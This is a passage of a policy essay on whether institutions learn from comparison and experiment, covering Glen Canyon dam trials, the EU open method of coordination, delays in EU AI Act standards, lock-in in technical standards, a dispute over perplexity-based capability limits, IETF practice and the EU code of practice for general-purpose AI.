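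But after more than twenty years of the directive, comparing results has not made governments deal with all the known causes of harm to rivers. Fertiliser runoff from farmland harms many rivers, for example, and a basin authority can usually measure it but not overrule the agriculture ministry. The countries learned to assess their rivers in similar ways much faster than they learned to clean them up, or perhaps to pay for the cleanup.

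### How rare are real experiments?

In a 2013 review, Martin Westgate, Gene Likens and David Lindenmayer tried to count the ecological projects that used adaptive management. Their search found 1,336 articles, but only 61 of these, under 5 per cent, claimed to put adaptive management into practice. Those 61 articles described 54 projects, of which only 13 were supported by published monitoring data. Even those 13 varied widely in whether they used a model, kept up their monitoring and compared different actions.

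The 13 out of 54 figure is more informative than the 5 per cent figure, because all 54 projects said they were doing adaptive management. Many of the articles outside the 5 per cent may have only discussed the idea, so they cannot all be counted as failures. Some of the other 41 projects may have collected data without publishing it, but other managers could not have learned much from those projects.

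Walters, who had worked on such programmes himself, had found much the same. In 1997 he reviewed 25 attempts to plan adaptive management of rivers and coasts. Seven had led to large experiments, and he considered only two of those well designed. In some cases, the modelling had gone on indefinitely instead of leading to a trial. In others, managers thought an experiment would be too expensive or too risky for the ecosystem, officials defended their own interests, or people who cared about the environment disagreed about which parts of it to protect.

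Ten years later, after more than 100 attempts around the world, Walters judged that most had failed because no experiment ever took place. He gave three main reasons: agencies lacked the money for extra monitoring, decision-makers were unwilling to admit they didn't know what would work, and few people were willing to do the hard work of organising a trial.

### Is the idea at fault, or its funding and politics?

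All three of Walters's reasons concern institutions, and recent events at Glen Canyon support his view. The government cancelled one flood largely because it lacked monitoring staff, and turned down the 2026 releases even though the river had met the thresholds. Better experimental design would not have prevented either decision.

But more money would not have solved every problem. The scientists had only one canyon to study, and its temperature and trout numbers changed while they were studying the chub. The trials also involved conflicting goals. Even after a perfect experiment on cold-water releases, the Secretary would still have had to judge how many millions of dollars it was worth spending to protect a threatened fish.

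The contrast between sand and fish suggests that experiments work best when effects appear quickly and are easy to isolate. Sandbars respond to a flood within days, scientists can measure them before and after, and the government has repeated the floods several times, whereas chub respond over years to several causes at once. With steadier funding, the programme would probably have learned a good deal more about sand and somewhat more about fish.

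Questions about which AI safety test works best look more like the sandbar question, because a regulator can compare tests within weeks and repeat the comparison when new models appear. Questions about AI's effects on employment or politics look more like the chub question. Those effects develop slowly and the models keep changing during the trial, so a regulator that waited for a clean result might never get one.

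The political failures are too common to dismiss as bad luck. If a method works only when funding is steady and officials readily admit ignorance, its designers have to plan for the many times when neither is true. At Glen Canyon, the cost of a release falls largely on the dam's power revenues and the utilities that buy its electricity, so those utilities have good reason to oppose every release. AI developers would be in a similar position if each trial delayed their products. A government could pay for the trials from a fund set aside in advance, and require officials either to run a trial when its conditions are met or to publish a reason for refusing. These measures would make it harder for one side to block trials simply by objecting each year, though they would not have produced more water in 2026.

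## Did EU governments learn from one another under the open method of coordination?

Under the open method of coordination (OMC), EU governments tried to learn from one another in employment and social policy without a binding law. They set common aims, reported on their national policies and reviewed one another's results, and a government that ignored the advice paid no fine. By contrast, they compared their rivers under a binding law, and the Court of Justice could stop them from approving projects that made the water worse. The OMC is probably the largest trial so far of relying on little more than peer review.

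### Where the method came from

To prepare for a single currency, the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 introduced common guidelines for national economic policies. Borrás and Radaelli's *Recalibrating the Open Method of Coordination* (2010) treats these guidelines as the first real form of the method. In 1997 EU governments, most of them social democratic, added an employment chapter to the Treaty of Amsterdam and launched the European Employment Strategy. According to Kröger's *The Open Method of Coordination* (2009), ordinary EU legislation was not practical because national welfare systems differed so much and the EU had limited means of solving problems in this field.

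EU leaders named the method at a summit in Lisbon in March 2000. They wanted the EU to have the world's most competitive knowledge-based economy by 2010. They and their successors applied the method to poverty, pensions and health care, and looser versions appeared in education and research.

Borrás and Radaelli argue that governments choose a procedure like the open method of coordination (OMC) when they disagree about what a policy should achieve and whether the EU should have a say in it. The procedure lets them keep talking and perhaps agree later. Both the goals and the methods were therefore unsettled when the OMC began, as they are in AI safety.

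### One cycle in employment policy

A hypothetical country where few people over 55 have jobs would have gone through the employment strategy like this:

1. The Commission proposed guidelines, and national ministers agreed on them. One guideline might ask governments to keep older people in work for longer. At Lisbon the leaders also set a number, which was to raise the share of working-age people with jobs from 61 per cent to as near 70 per cent as possible by 2010.
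2. The government wrote a national plan with its own targets and measures. It might decide to end subsidies for early retirement and pay for retraining.
3. It reported its results using common indicators, such as the employment rate for people aged 55 to 64, so that other countries could compare them with their own.
4. Officials from the Commission and other countries reviewed the plan and the results. One of them might describe a retraining scheme that had worked better elsewhere.
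5. Ministers revised the guidelines, and the cycle started again.

At first the cycle took a year, a short time for a retraining scheme to show results. In 2005 the governments lengthened it to three years.

### What 52 articles found

Borrás and Radaelli reviewed the research ten years after Lisbon. They selected the 52 articles on the OMC that appeared in journals in the Social Sciences Citation Index, a database of academic publications, and had been cited at least once by early June 2010. Nineteen dealt with the employment strategy and 15 with social policy. Borrás and Radaelli then counted the effects each article reported.

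| Reported effect | Articles |
| --- | --- |
| Information spread, or governments or officials learned | 25 |
| Cheap talk, meaning words without action | 14 |
| National policies became more alike | 8 |
| The OMC complemented binding law | 6 |
| None of these | 15 |

The counts add up to 68 because some articles reported several effects.

Learning ranks first, but the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests. Of the 52 articles, 29 contained no original data, and only one relied on explicit quantitative methods. Only 11 studied particular countries; the other 41 covered the EU as a whole and used countries as illustrations. Some of the 25 articles may therefore rest on the same few cases. The learning category is also very broad. It could include both an official who hears about a Danish training scheme at a meeting and a government that adopts the scheme. Borrás and Radaelli warn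 that the sample is biased, and they also discuss books and other studies.

### Who learned, and from whom

In a separate 2008 review, Radaelli looked at who had learned from whom. He found some evidence of learning among the people who met at EU level. He found limited evidence that national governments had adopted ideas from the EU, mostly about economic policy and where the EU's powers should end, and almost no evidence that EU or national policymakers had learned from local practice.

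Experimentalist governance depends heavily on learning from local practice. If a job centre in Porto finds a better way to help people back into work, somebody has to notice, tell the ministry and bring the result to the next review. Under the OMC, few ideas travelled, and most of those went from Brussels to the capitals.

Sandra Kröger's study of social policy in France and Germany, which Borrás and Radaelli summarise, found no effect of the OMC on reforms. Only a small minority of the people involved in national policy knew about the action plans that their governments sent to Brussels. The main reforms in those plans had begun before the OMC existed, so the governments were reporting what they already meant to do. The one possible side effect was more attention in both countries to homelessness, heavy personal debt and the situation of ethnic minorities.

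A book on employment policy edited by Martin Heidenreich and Jonathan Zeitlin in 2009 is more favourable, though its contributors found that the effects varied considerably between countries. In one chapter, Jelle Visser suggested that the method worked mainly by getting governments to recognise their own failures. Other contributors linked learning in the Baltic countries to the conditions for joining the EU, and learning in Spain and Poland to their economic and political dependence on it. This makes the evidence of learning harder to interpret, because a government that wants membership or money has a reason to adopt EU ideas whether or not it finds them convincing. Zeitlin also co-developed the theory that these cases are supposed to support.

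The OMC sometimes helped people who already wanted a reform. According to research by Bart Vanhercke, key figures in Belgian pension policy used the EU process to push for changes they favoured. Mikkel Mailand found that the method had less impact where the national parties agreed with one another. This makes sense if people used the method mainly to support their side in domestic arguments.

Büchs (2009) points out that optimists and pessimists about the OMC have partly been answering different questions. Optimists ask whether it influences national policy at all, and Büchs agrees that it can, by spreading ideas. Pessimists ask whether it strengthens Europe's welfare states, and Büchs concludes that it has largely failed to prevent cuts. The pessimists' question is closer to the one that matters for designing AI institutions, because regulators who exchange ideas may still fail to reduce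 harm.

### Why officials learned more than governments did

Peer review works best when officials admit what has gone wrong, but a civil servant presenting a national pension scheme in Brussels has good reason to make it look successful. Borrás and Radaelli report that officials' interest in defending their national models hindered technical comparison. They also cite Miriam Hartlapp's finding that the method's tools often led participants to bargain, and people who are bargaining tend to hide their weak points. Governments firmly rejected attempts to name and shame poor performers.

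Targets discouraged exploration too. One Lisbon target was to raise research spending to 3 per cent of GDP. Suppose a government must choose between expanding an old research subsidy, which will certainly raise the figure, and trying a cheap new scheme that may fail. Other countries could learn more from the new scheme, but the old subsidy will look better in the next report. Borrás and Radaelli conclude that targets, prescriptions and monitoring from above hindered the experiments that the method was supposed to encourage.

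The people who attended the meetings often did not make the decisions at home. Kröger's survey of the literature reports that participants faced language barriers and had too many documents and too little time to discuss them, and that few senior politicians took part. Officials who learned something often failed to pass it on to their superiors in their ministries. Local authorities and charities might have carried lessons in both directions, but they were little involved in most policy areas.

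The 2005 reform probably weakened peer review further. Besides lengthening the cycle, it moved much of the discussion into bilateral exchanges between the Commission and each government. The reform followed a critical report by a group under Wim Kok, a former Dutch prime minister. Defenders of the OMC complained that Kok's group had never systematically examined the evidence on how the method was performing. If they were right, the governments changed the method without learning much from its record.

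### Why effects are hard to attribute

If a government expands childcare a year after a peer review recommends it, the cause may instead be similar advice from the OECD, a new minister after an election, or employers' complaints about a shortage of workers. All EU members took part in the employment strategy, so researchers have no comparable group of members outside it.

The governments helped write the common guidelines, so a country that seems to follow EU advice may be following an idea that its own officials contributed. Ministers' accounts of the EU's influence are also unreliable, because they may blame Brussels for an unpopular reform and take credit for a popular one.

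A lack of effect is just as hard to prove. In earlier work, Büchs noted that average social spending fell and poverty rose between the late 1990s and the late 2000s, but poverty might have risen further without the OMC. Changes of government are a slightly better test, because the EU process continues while national politics changes. Anna Gwiazda found that labour market reforms in Italy and Poland stopped and started depending on how pro-European the ruling parties were, which suggests that domestic politics mattered more than the reviews.

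The OMC's smaller achievements are easier to see. Some of the studies in Kröger's survey found that national statistics improved and ministries cooperated more closely. Both are useful before a comparison, but governments could have achieved them without reviewing one another's policies.

### Firmer reporting duties for energy and climate

The EU tried a stronger version of the design in 2018. Its regulation on energy and climate governance requires every government to write a plan for 2030, send a draft to the Commission, consider the Commission's recommendations and publish its reasons for rejecting any of them. *The challenge of ratcheting up climate ambitions* (Bocquillon and Maltby, 2024) studies the first cycle using official documents and 23 interviews with officials, campaigners and other experts.

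The final plans were more ambitious than the drafts:

| EU target for 2030 at the time | Pressure on each country | Draft plans | Final plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut emissions by 40% from 1990 | Legally binding national limits in many sectors | Roughly on target | About 41% |
| Get 32% of energy from renewables | A published formula for each country's fair share | 1.6 points short | 1.1 to 1.7 points above |
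| Improve energy efficiency by 32.5% | No binding national target | About 6 points short | About 3 points short |

Bocquillon and Maltby stress that the plans missed only the target with the weakest pressure behind it, energy efficiency. They credit part of the improvement to governments knowing that the EU could impose stricter rules, a threat close to a penalty default. With only three targets, the link between pressure and success could easily be a coincidence. The efficiency plans improved by about 3 points, roughly as much as the renewable energy plans, but started much further behind.

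It is doubtful how much governments learned from one another. After the Commission published the shortfalls, France, Greece and Bulgaria said they would slightly raise their renewable energy targets. They may have discovered a better policy or simply given way to pressure. Some governments raised a target without changing the measures meant to reach it, and many ignored the Commission's recommendations or gave superficial answers. Bocquillon and Maltby found only modest learning between countries.

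The regulation made information public, but few people used it. The plans were long, technical and hard to compare. Environmental groups compared them and identified countries that lagged behind, mostly for a specialist audience. The Commission published no official ranking and largely avoided blaming individual governments, for fear of alienating them. Public consultation varied between countries. Poland, for example, allowed five weeks for comments on its draft and did not say how it had used them.

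The EU raised its targets sharply for the second cycle, and governments again improved their plans between the draft and final versions. The EU aimed to cut emissions from transport, buildings, farming, small industry and waste by 40 per cent from 2005 levels. According to the European Commission's *EU-wide assessment of the final updated national energy and climate plans* (2025), the draft plans fell more than 6 percentage points short of this target, and the final plans about 2 points short. Total emissions were on course to fall by about 54 per cent from 1990, against a target of 55 per cent. Energy efficiency lagged again, with a projected improvement of 8.1 per cent against a target of 11.7 per cent. Belgium, Estonia and Poland had still not submitted final plans almost a year after the deadline.

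According to the Commission's assessment, the projected cut in total emissions also depends on EU laws such as the carbon market and emission limits for new vehicles, so the review process can account for only part of it. The gap for transport, buildings and the other sectors in that group had narrowed to about 1.5 points by November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Climate Action Progress Report 2026* (2026).

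The Commission planned to propose a revised regulation in the last quarter of 2026. Its officials wanted to turn national climate plans from a reporting exercise into "credible investment roadmaps", according to Carbon Pulse's *EU eyes ‘Governance 2.0’ to turn national climate plans into investment roadmaps* (2026).

### What became of the method

In 2011 the EU started the European Semester, a yearly timetable for coordinating national budgets and economic policies, and the employment strategy became part of it. Governments still agree on employment guidelines and report to one another, but the process also produces recommendations for each country and runs alongside the EU's rules on public debt.

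The social policy version also survived. *Inside the Social OMC's Learning Tools* (Lelie and Vanhercke 2013) explains that governments renewed it in 2011 partly because they hoped it would counter a tendency in the EU to treat social protection only as a cost. Lelie and Vanhercke judge its peer reviews and indicators more open and more forceful than critics had assumed. Lelie worked for Belgium's social security ministry, so this is partly an insider's view, though an insider may also notice effects that published reports miss.

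From 2021, governments that wanted grants and loans from the EU's pandemic recovery fund had to plan reforms that addressed many of the EU's recommendations for their country. They had until the end of August 2026 to complete these reforms. In 2024 the EU also replaced the yearly national reform programmes with plans lasting four or five years. By 2026 the OMC was one part of a system that also used money and budget rules. The money and rules may have made governments more likely to act on advice, but they make the effect of peer review even harder to isolate.

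### What the record implies for AI regulators

Suppose ten national AI regulators meet twice a year to compare their safety tests. Judging by the OMC, their specialists would develop a common vocabulary and learn much about one another's methods, but national practice might hardly change. A specialist might discover that another country's test detects dangerous abilities that the test at home misses, write a memo about it and get no response.

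Each agency could send someone with the authority to change its tests, and could publish a decision on every serious finding by a fixed date. The energy and climate plans show that a government can meet a duty to give reasons with a superficial answer. So the other regulators would have to be willing to call such an answer inadequate, in public if necessary.

The forum would also need to handle reports of failures separately from rankings. A regulator that expects to be ranked has little reason to reveal that its main test missed a dangerous model. It might be more candid in a closed session, and the forum could publish the technical lesson without naming the country, but citizens would then find it harder to hold their regulator to account. The people who run the tests and handle incidents should also attend, because the open method of coordination made little use of what people at that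 level knew.

AI regulators could measure the effect of peer review better than the EU did. Before each meeting, every agency could record which tests it planned to use over the next year. If several agencies then changed their plans to adopt a test discussed at the meeting, that would be some evidence that the meeting influenced them. Regulators could learn more by giving detailed results to half the agencies a few months early and comparing what the two groups did, as long as the results revealed no urgent danger.

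In some ways, AI regulators have an easier task than employment ministries, because they can all test the same model, whereas no two countries have the same labour market. A good test is also easier to copy than a pension reform, since an agency may be able to adopt it without persuading a parliament, the unions and other ministries. The comparison with employment policy holds better for AI's effects on jobs or public services, which also depend on national institutions.

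Other differences make peer review among AI regulators harder. A poor employment policy mostly hurts a country's own people, but a country that lets a dangerous model spread exposes everyone else, so the others cannot simply wait for it to learn. Much of the evidence belongs to companies, and the most alarming results may be too dangerous to share widely. The Commission collected EU governments' reports and chased the late ones, but no equivalent body has authority over the United States and China, where many leading developers are based.

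## Do standards arrive in time, and can they be corrected?

Ten national regulators can compare AI safety tests more easily if they already follow the same written method. The case for writing that method early assumes that a committee can finish in time and can correct the text later if it proves wrong. The EU's work on standards for its AI Act has been a test of the first assumption since 2023. There is less evidence from AI on the second, because the Act's first harmonised standard is only a few weeks old, but economists have argued about similar cases since the 1980s.

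### The EU's AI standards by date

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI about six months after ChatGPT's release, while the Act was still a proposal. Most of the dates below come from the European Parliament's timeline, but the date CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 comes from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*.

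| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final AI Act |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission extends the deadline to August |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the new deadline |
| May or June 2026 | EU lawmakers postpone the duties for high-risk AI |
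| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286, on quality management |
| October 2026 | EN 18286 becomes the first harmonised standard under the Act |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties start for stand-alone high-risk systems, 16 months late |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties start for high-risk AI inside regulated products, 12 months late |

Sources disagree about when lawmakers adopted the postponement, which is part of Regulation 2026/1744. The European Parliament's research service says that Parliament and the Council of national ministers adopted it on 29 May 2026, but *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) puts Parliament's vote in June. On either date, companies had at most a little over two months' notice that the duties due in August would not apply.

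Lawmakers gave the missing standards as one reason for the delay. But the Act never made the duties depend on standards, because a company can work out its own way to comply. Lawmakers could have let the duties start on time, with more expense and legal risk for companies, but they chose to make the public wait for the Act's protections. A job applicant whom biased software rejects in 2026, for example, won't have protections that were originally due by then.

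Raposo instead argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. Raposo considers the changes mostly cosmetic and thinks the EU has only gained time. If Raposo is right, finishing the standards will not solve the main problem.

### Slow committees or missing knowledge?

EN 18286 took about three years and five months from request to citation in the Official Journal, which is fast for a European standard. CEN-CENELEC cite a Commission evaluation that put the average at 6.1 years in 2024. The Commission's first deadline for the AI standards allowed 23 months, less than a third of that average, and the Act's final text existed for only the last nine. So the standard was late partly because the deadline was unrealistic.

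The rest of the standards are still in development. If they take the average time, the Commission will cite them in mid-2029, almost a year after the last high-risk duties begin. If they take four years, they will arrive in May 2027, about seven months before stand-alone systems have to comply.

Part of the delay is procedural and adds nothing to anyone's knowledge of AI. CEN-CENELEC report that standards took an average of 1.2 years to go from publication to citation. They used to offer finished standards to the Commission in quarterly batches, which took 0.3 years, and the Commission took another 0.9. They now offer each standard as soon as they publish it, and the Commission had cut its part to 0.7 years by 2026. EN 18286 went from adoption to citation in about three months, so this delay can be much shorter when people want it to be.

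Missing knowledge probably explains more of the remaining delay. The Commission's request also covers risk management, data quality, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The same joint committee is responsible for the whole programme under the same rules, and the first standard it finished, on quality management, required the least knowledge of AI. Auditors have checked quality management systems for decades, whereas researchers still disagree about how to measure whether a hiring system will work well for unfamiliar kinds of applicants. One finished standard is weak evidence, though, and the committee may have assigned more people to it.

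A committee with no compulsory voting periods could probably have published something close to EN 18286 in April 2025. On robustness, it might have published a list of things for companies to consider, and working a year faster would only have produced that list sooner.

Neither explanation covers general-purpose models, because the Commission has not asked any committee to write standards for them.

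### The plan to go from six years to four

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new law on standardisation, which it expects to cut the average development time from six years to four. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes the main changes:

- The Commission would set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests.
- It could fall back on "common specifications" when a standard is not ready.
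- Companies could use interim texts to help show that they comply while a committee is still working on the full standard.
- The EU could make more use of specifications from outside the official bodies, and other standards organisations could help with urgent or very specialised work.

CEN and CENELEC missed two deadlines, which suggests that deadlines will do little where the experts don't yet know what to write. The outside specifications look more useful for AI, because they could bring in tests that others have already tried. A committee could use an interim text to try out a method before settling on it, but companies that have built their compliance around that text will lobby to keep it.

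The proposal would also oblige standards bodies to ensure effective participation by small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities. SMEUnited, which represents small businesses, objects in a sponsored article, EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), that the proposal risks reducing the role of small companies to supporting EU legislation. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants an expert centre to steer the work. Parliament and the Council still have to agree to these measures, so they may come too late for the first AI standards.

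### Who writes the standards?

A faster committee could also be less accountable, and outsiders already find it hard to see who sits on the AI committee. In July 2025 a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. The European Commission's reply identifies the group as Corporate Europe Observatory.

The group complained about Joint Technical Committee 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up to write the AI standards. According to the European Ombudsman's letter opening the inquiry, the group objected that the Commission had not required the two bodies to publish the members' names or the interests they represent. It also said that the minutes were secret and that big technology companies dominated the work. In April 2026 the Ombudsman asked for a meeting to find out whether the Commission could legally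 require more openness (Anjinho, 2026).

The European Ombudsman gave her decision on 25 November, finding no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it meaningfully reviews the content of standards before approving them. She also noted its work to involve civil society. But she encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open, and made several suggestions.

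Openness matters for correcting a standard as well as for fairness. Suppose a standard recommends a cheap test that later misses a serious fault. The committee needs new research if nobody knew of a better test in 2026, but it needs different members if a company's employee talked the others out of a better test because it was expensive. Outsiders can't tell which remedy to ask for without the minutes or a list of members.

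### Lock-in and the keyboard

People may keep using a standard even when everyone knows it is poor. The economic historian Paul David made this idea famous in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). The QWERTY keyboard dates from the typewriters of the 1870s. Typists learned it because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. In the 1930s August Dvorak patented a layout that was supposed to be faster. David cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists paid for itself within ten days of full-time work, yet hardly anyone switched.

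*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (W. Brian Arthur, 1989) showed how chance can determine which technology wins. In a simple version of the model, companies choose one after another between safety tests A and B. Each company is equally likely to favour either test, and values its favourite 4 points more than the other. Every earlier user adds 1 point to a test's value, because there are more trained staff and more results for comparison.

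At first each company picks its favourite, so the lead moves up or down by one at random. Once A is 5 users ahead, even a company that favours B gets more from A, and nobody chooses B again. One test eventually takes over in this way, on average after 25 companies (5²). Both tests are equally likely to take over, even if one is better at finding dangerous abilities, because companies earn no points for that.

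Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked the evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They argued that the Navy experiments were badly designed and that Dvorak himself had probably been involved. In a 1956 test for the US government by Earle Strong, ten typists who switched to the Dvorak keyboard needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. They then improved more slowly than a group that practised on QWERTY. Dvorak's supporters have accused Strong of bias too. Liebowitz and Margolis also rejected the story that VHS video recorders beat a better rival, Betamax, by luck. VHS tapes could record for longer, which mattered to buyers.

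They argue more broadly that a much better product gives someone a reason to pay for the switch. For example, a keyboard company could train typists for free and recover the money from sales. In a 1995 article, they also separated avoidable mistakes from choices that were sensible at the time and regretted only because people later learned more. They count only avoidable mistakes as market failures, and found few convincing examples.

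They have the stronger argument about keyboards, but safety standards differ in two ways. First, the inventor of a more sensitive safety test may struggle to sell it, because the developer would pay for the test while most of the benefit went to other people. Second, an early AI committee is quite likely to make a choice that is sensible at the time but that it later regrets, and someone would still have to replace the standard.

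In the EU, replacing a harmonised standard requires a new draft, vote and citation. Removing one can be simpler. Under the 2012 standardisation law, a national government or the European Parliament can formally object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. Until the Commission acts, a company that follows an outdated test keeps its presumption of conformity.

Governments can replace an official standard, though slowly, as the United States did with encryption. It adopted the Data Encryption Standard in 1977, and critics soon warned that its keys were too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a key in 56 hours. The government had already invited replacements. Cryptographers submitted 15 designs and spent years trying to break one another's, and the winner became the new standard in 2001. The replacement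 was a success, but it came 24 years after the original, even though anyone with enough computing power could demonstrate the original's weakness.

### The dispute over perplexity

AI companies are now arguing about a measure that some of them might use to limit their own models. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), developers would need adequate safeguards before each step up in capability.

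Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model always gives the correct next fragment of a word a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is lower when the model predicts better. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large body of text.

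OpenAI has tracked the score since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The loss on private computer code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1, so the second decimal place of any limit would matter a great deal.

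The measure is attractive because developers already calculate it and it improves fairly predictably. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one of several measures. Mowshowitz also quotes someone at the AI evaluator METR who prefers it to counting computing power. A limit on computing power weakens as developers learn to train equally good models with less of it, whereas a limit on loss would still apply to those models.

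Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Kaplan argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which they reward a model for good answers or successful actions. The effects of reinforcement learning don't appear in the pretraining loss.

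The omission can be large. The Rupture Brief reports, using Kaplan's figures, that GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a broader index of capability. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and an early version of o1 that September.

Suppose a committee had met between those releases and banned any model with a loss below 0.90. The rule would have been reasonable, since until then lower loss had usually gone with greater ability. But it would have allowed both models, and within months it would have failed to cover one of the biggest advances of the year. It might even have encouraged developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path".

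Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.80 at OpenAI isn't comparable to 0.80 at Anthropic. A company close to a limit could pick code that is harder to predict. Models also split text into fragments of different lengths, so loss per fragment is misleading unless converted to loss per character. An outside evaluator could solve much of this by testing every model on the same secret text. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's two essays mention no outside checks, while Kaplan suggests placing evaluators inside the companies.

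Despite their dispute, Pachocki and Kaplan both want companies to share measurements. If companies published their loss alongside several other scores, everyone could see when the scores stopped moving together, as they did with o1. A limit on loss alone would give companies a reason to pursue progress that loss doesn't measure.

OpenAI expects the limits to change over time, which would help if one turned out to be too high or too low. Replacing perplexity itself would be harder, because any company whose models looked less capable by perplexity than by a newer measure would have a good reason to defend perplexity.

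### Working programs before a full standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, can find some mistakes before finishing a standard. Anyone can join its working groups, which discuss drafts on public mailing lists and decide without formal votes. The computer scientist David Clark summed up its approach in 1992 as "rough consensus and running code".

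Under the IETF's 1996 rules, a specification first became a Proposed Standard, which usually didn't require a working program. To advance, it needed at least two programs, written by separate teams from different code, that could work with each other. The group had to remove any feature that lacked two working versions before the specification could move up. The IETF simplified its levels in 2011, but a full Internet Standard still needs two independent programs that work together, widespread use, and successful operational experience.

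This allows exploration within standardization. The teams all work from one text but build different programs from it, so they can discover an ambiguous sentence when their programs can't communicate.

The IETF's work on TLS 1.3, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, went further than the rules required. The group spent about four years on it and wrote 28 drafts. When browser makers tested some of the drafts on real connections, some of the connections failed because equipment elsewhere on the network blocked messages it didn't recognise. The group changed the new protocol to look more like the old one, the browser makers tested it again, and the IETF published it in August 2018. Without these tests, the group would probably have found the problem only after publication.

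The method has limits even on the internet. Many specifications never advance beyond Proposed Standard because companies already use them and see little point in more paperwork. The IETF's standards have also been subject to lock-in. IPv4, the internet's older addressing system, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses. The IETF published its successor, IPv6, in 1995, but only about a fifth of Google's users were connecting over IPv6 when it became a full Internet Standard in 2017.

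Two laboratories can run the same AI safety test, get the same result and both miss the danger, whereas it is easy to see whether two internet programs can exchange messages. A committee that borrowed the IETF's rule for AI safety tests would therefore need to add a check on accuracy. It could require two independent teams to get matching results from the same models and to detect a known fault, such as the extra errors in the models that researchers had adjusted to sound warmer.

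A committee could run such trials through the interim texts in the Commission's proposal. It could publish two rival tests for a fixed period and let companies use either as partial evidence of compliance. It would then add a test to the full standard only if that test had found the known faults. If neither had, the committee would have to let both texts expire, even though some companies would already have paid for tools to run the tests.

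## How present AI safety rules combine the two designs

Developers of the most capable AI models already work under several sets of rules while the standards committees catch up. The EU has a code of practice for them, and its member states are setting up supervised trials of other AI systems. Three American states have passed safety laws. The developers have also written rules for themselves, and government institutes in several countries test models together. Sabel and Zeitlin's four elements suggest what to ask about each arrangement:

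1. Do the parties share a goal that they can revise?
2. May those bound by the rule choose their own means?
3. Do they report their results, and does anyone compare them?
4. Does the comparison change the rule?

Even if companies choose their own methods and file a report every month, nobody will learn which methods work unless someone compares the reports.

### The EU code of practice

The AI Act gives extra duties to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, but only outlines those duties, and the code of practice provides the detail. The EU's AI Office organised the drafting, which took eleven months. Thirteen scientists led the work, and more than 1,000 people from industry, universities, civil society and governments contributed over four rounds, according to interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice*. Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias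 Samwald chaired the drafting of the safety chapter, with six vice-chairs, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. CEN and CENELEC had started more than a year earlier but adopted their first AI standard a year after the code was published. National standards bodies had no vote on the code, which saved time but removed a check.

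A developer that signs the safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, agrees to do the following:

1. Write a safety framework and reassess it at least every 12 months.
2. Define measurable tiers for each main risk, including at least one tier that its model has not reached, and describe the precautions that each tier would trigger.
3. Estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far.
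4. Test each model, estimate the risk, and proceed only if the risk is acceptable with a safety margin.
5. Send the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the day of release, and usually update it every six months for its most capable models.
6. Report serious incidents within 2 days if they severely disrupt critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.

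The code leaves the most important judgement to the developer. Every developer must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. But each developer sets its own risk tiers and decides how much risk is acceptable, as long as it justifies those decisions to the AI Office.

The code is more specific about management. It presumes that a developer has assigned responsibilities properly if, among other things, a board committee oversees the risks and the executive who monitors them does not also run research or products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds a detailed checklist and compares these arrangements with practice in other safety-critical industries. The EU is therefore standardizing management, where those industries have long experience,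 while developers still explore how to measure and limit AI's dangers.

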